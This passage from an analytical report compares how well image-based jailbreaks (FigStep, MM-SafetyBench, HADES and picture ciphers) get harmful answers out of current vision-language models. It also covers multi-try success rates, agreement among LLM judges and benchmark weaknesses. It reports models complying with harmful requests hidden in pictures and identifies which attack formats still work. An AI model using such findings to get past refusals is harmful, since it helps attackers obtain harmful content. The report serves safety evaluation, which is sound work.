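XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, apparently the web version of the same study, gives GPT-5.2 the highest score on standard image benchmarks, with 92.1% of its replies rated safe. That leaves 7.9% unsafe, compared with at most 1.4% in any of OpenAI's four categories. The two sets of requests differ, so the figures don't contradict each other. Results also varied with the kind of harm. The models did well on SIUO's pairings of safe text and safe pictures, but scored as low as 44% on memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge.

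Azulay and colleagues reran five older picture attacks on the six models they had tested with their ciphers and riddles. Three came from MM-SafetyBench (written words, a generated scene, and both together). The others were FigStep and HADES, a 2024 attack that uses specially made pictures to hide and amplify a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered within five tries.

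| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 3.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| Written words | 5.7 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| Generated scene | 10.8 | 7.6 | 22.2 | 6.3 | 48.7 | 56.3 |
| Scene and written words | 6.1 | 6.8 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 44.6 | 60.8 |
| HADES | 2.0 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 32.0 |

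FigStep is clearly less effective than it was. Its success rate averages 21.7% here, compared with 82.5% on the six open VLMs of 2023, where Gong and colleagues also allowed five tries. They used different questions and judged the answers by hand, so the size of the drop is uncertain. On GPT-5.2, FigStep now gets answers to only about six of 159 requests.

Yet the attack still works on nearly half of the requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, a higher rate than any of Azulay and colleagues' own attacks achieved on this model, including the picture cipher at 40.9%. The same model answered only 5.0% of requests in MM-SafetyBench's written-words format. Both attacks put harmful words into a picture, but the model's protection against the written-words format evidently doesn't extend to the other attack.

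The two Qwen models are just as uneven. The larger one is far more vulnerable to FigStep, and the smaller one to the other four attacks. The table shows that resisting one typographic attack is poor evidence of resisting another. A model trained to refuse examples of one attack may learn their format instead of the harm in them, though the table can't show whether this happened.

Generated scenes now jailbreak all six models more often than written words do, although the difference on Claude is only about two requests. On LLaVA in 2023, written words worked much better than scenes. Newer models may be better at recognising what a scene is meant to convey, or their developers may have concentrated on blocking harmful writing in pictures.

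The table doesn't show how well these attacks work on the latest models, because several of the models in it have successors. OpenAI has released GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and the GPT-6 family since GPT-5.2, Google has released Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the Qwen developers have released Qwen3.5. Good results for Opus 5 wouldn't show whether FigStep still works on Anthropic's small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, because Opus 5 is much larger.

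### One try or five

An attacker can usually try again, so the number of tries changes the result a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 15.1% of the picture-cipher requests on a single try and 40.9% within five. If every try had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the success rate over $k$ tries would be

$$\text{ASR}_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.151$ and $k=5$, this gives $1-0.849^5$, or about 56%. The measured figure is 15 points lower, most likely because some requests are much harder than others. If request $i$ has its own chance $p_i$, the average over $N$ requests is

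$$\text{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

This is lower than the simple formula's result unless all the chances are equal or there is only one try. An easy request may succeed on three of its five tries but counts only once, and extra tries barely raise the chance of success for a request that the model almost always refuses.

The success rates measured for one and five tries, 15% and 41%, can't be used to predict what a patient attacker would achieve. Suppose 77 of the 159 requests each have a 31% chance of success per try and the other 82 have none. One try would then get about 24 answers (15%) and five tries about 65 (41%), which matches both measured rates, but even a hundred tries would get no further than 48%. Many other combinations of chances would also match. If the other 82 requests each had a small chance instead, the rate would keep rising with more tries.

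Azulay and colleagues' results show the same shortfall elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 8.2% of picture-cipher requests on one try. If every try had the same, independent chance of success, it would have answered about 35% within five tries, but the measured rate was 14.5%.

Some of the published five-try figures may not reflect five different attempts. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates for FigStep and all three MM-SafetyBench attacks are the same for one try and five. If the model's replies had varied, four more tries would probably have added at least one success among roughly 150 requests. Perhaps the tries produced identical replies, or the researchers made only one try. The single-try FigStep rates, 33.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, are more reliable for comparing models, and the gap between them is smaller than in the table.

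OpenAI reports its multi-turn jailbreak test results for different numbers of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. This is more informative than a single rate because it shows how quickly protection weakens as an attacker keeps trying.

### Deciding what counts as an answer

Matching refusal phrases is the easiest way to count successful attacks, but it counts nonsense as compliance. When Zong and colleagues switched to the Llama-Guard classifier, the smaller LLaVA's measured increase in compliance under attack nearly disappeared.

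A language model can judge whether a reply helps with the request. Azulay and colleagues used three, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had each sort replies into refusals, misunderstandings, partial compliance and full compliance. When there was no majority, they used the lowest rating. Only full compliance counted as a success, so vague or incomplete answers were excluded even if they contained something harmful.

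All three judges agreed on 84.3% of 3,975 replies and split on the other 624. The total equals 159 requests times five tries times five models, so the agreement figure may come from just one kind of attack.

| The judges disagreed between | Replies | Share of disagreements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding and full compliance | 221 | 35.4 |
| Refusal and misunderstanding | 194 | 31.1 |
| Partial and full compliance | 87 | 13.9 |
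| Refusal and partial compliance | 51 | 8.2 |
| Misunderstanding and partial compliance | 47 | 7.5 |
| Refusal and full compliance | 24 | 3.8 |

The judges rarely confused a refusal with full compliance, but in 221 cases (5.6% of all replies) they disagreed about whether a reply was off-topic or a complete answer to the harmful request. That much uncertainty could change the conclusion about GPT-5.2, where the attack success rate was 8.2%, but it matters little for Gemini 3 Flash, where the picture cipher's rate was 97.5%.

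Judges can also be wrong when they all agree, since language models may make the same mistakes. Two of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were among the models under attack, so they sometimes judged their own replies. The majority vote limits the effect of this overlap, because neither model could count a reply as a successful attack on its own.

Even when an answer is correctly judged a success, the model might have given it without the attack. Azulay and colleagues' main results don't include success rates for the same requests made plainly. One of their examples of a success on GPT-5.2 is a list of tools for collecting email addresses from websites, which many assistants might provide if someone typed the request. The picture cipher had only about 13 successes on GPT-5.2, so a few such requests would noticeably inflate its success rate. They would matter much less for a model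 that answers 90% of cipher requests but refuses nearly all harmful requests in plain text.

Failure to understand the picture causes the opposite error by making a model look safer than it is. Under both OpenAI's image scores and Anthropic's harmless response rates, a model gets credit for any reply that doesn't help with the harm, whether it refused or misunderstood. That is reasonable for estimating how often users get harmful answers today, but it is a poor way to predict how safe the next model will be, since that model may understand the picture. Azulay and colleagues found far more misunderstandings when they didn't explicitly tell the models to decode the pictures first, so a less thorough tester could have reported the same models as safer.

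### Flaws in the benchmarks

The common tests have weaknesses of their own.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Harmful words in a plain picture | A model can pass by refusing every picture in this format |
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful phrases moved into scenes or written words | Five of the 13 topics concern politics or advice, which models often answer as plain text |
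| VLSafe | Harmful requests with harmless photographs | The text already gives away the harm |
| SIUO | Harm that emerges from text and picture together | Some examples are borderline |
| HarmBench, adapted to pictures | Harmful requests originally written as text | Results depend on how well researchers turn the requests into pictures |
| OpenAI's image-input test | Disallowed requests combining text and images | Scores are near 100%, in only four categories |
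| VPI-Bench | Instructions planted on web pages, in chats and in e-mails | Some agents can read the same instructions as text |

When the text alone shows that a request is harmful, a developer can raise a model's score by improving its refusals of harmful text, even if the model doesn't use the picture. VLSafe is therefore useful for testing whether adding a picture weakens existing refusals, but not whether a model can detect harm in a picture.

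Azulay and colleagues avoided this problem for their stand-ins and riddles by replacing the harmful terms in each HarmBench request with neutral placeholders, so the model has to get the missing meaning from the pictures. But the results then depend on how well the model interprets the pictures and on the quality of the image generator, so a model can again seem safe because it didn't understand the request.

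Researchers can detect both problems by also giving the model each request in plain text and asking it a harmless question that it can answer only if it has understood the picture. If the model refuses the plain-text request and understands the picture, but answers the harmful request when the picture conveys it, the failure lies in how its refusals handle images.
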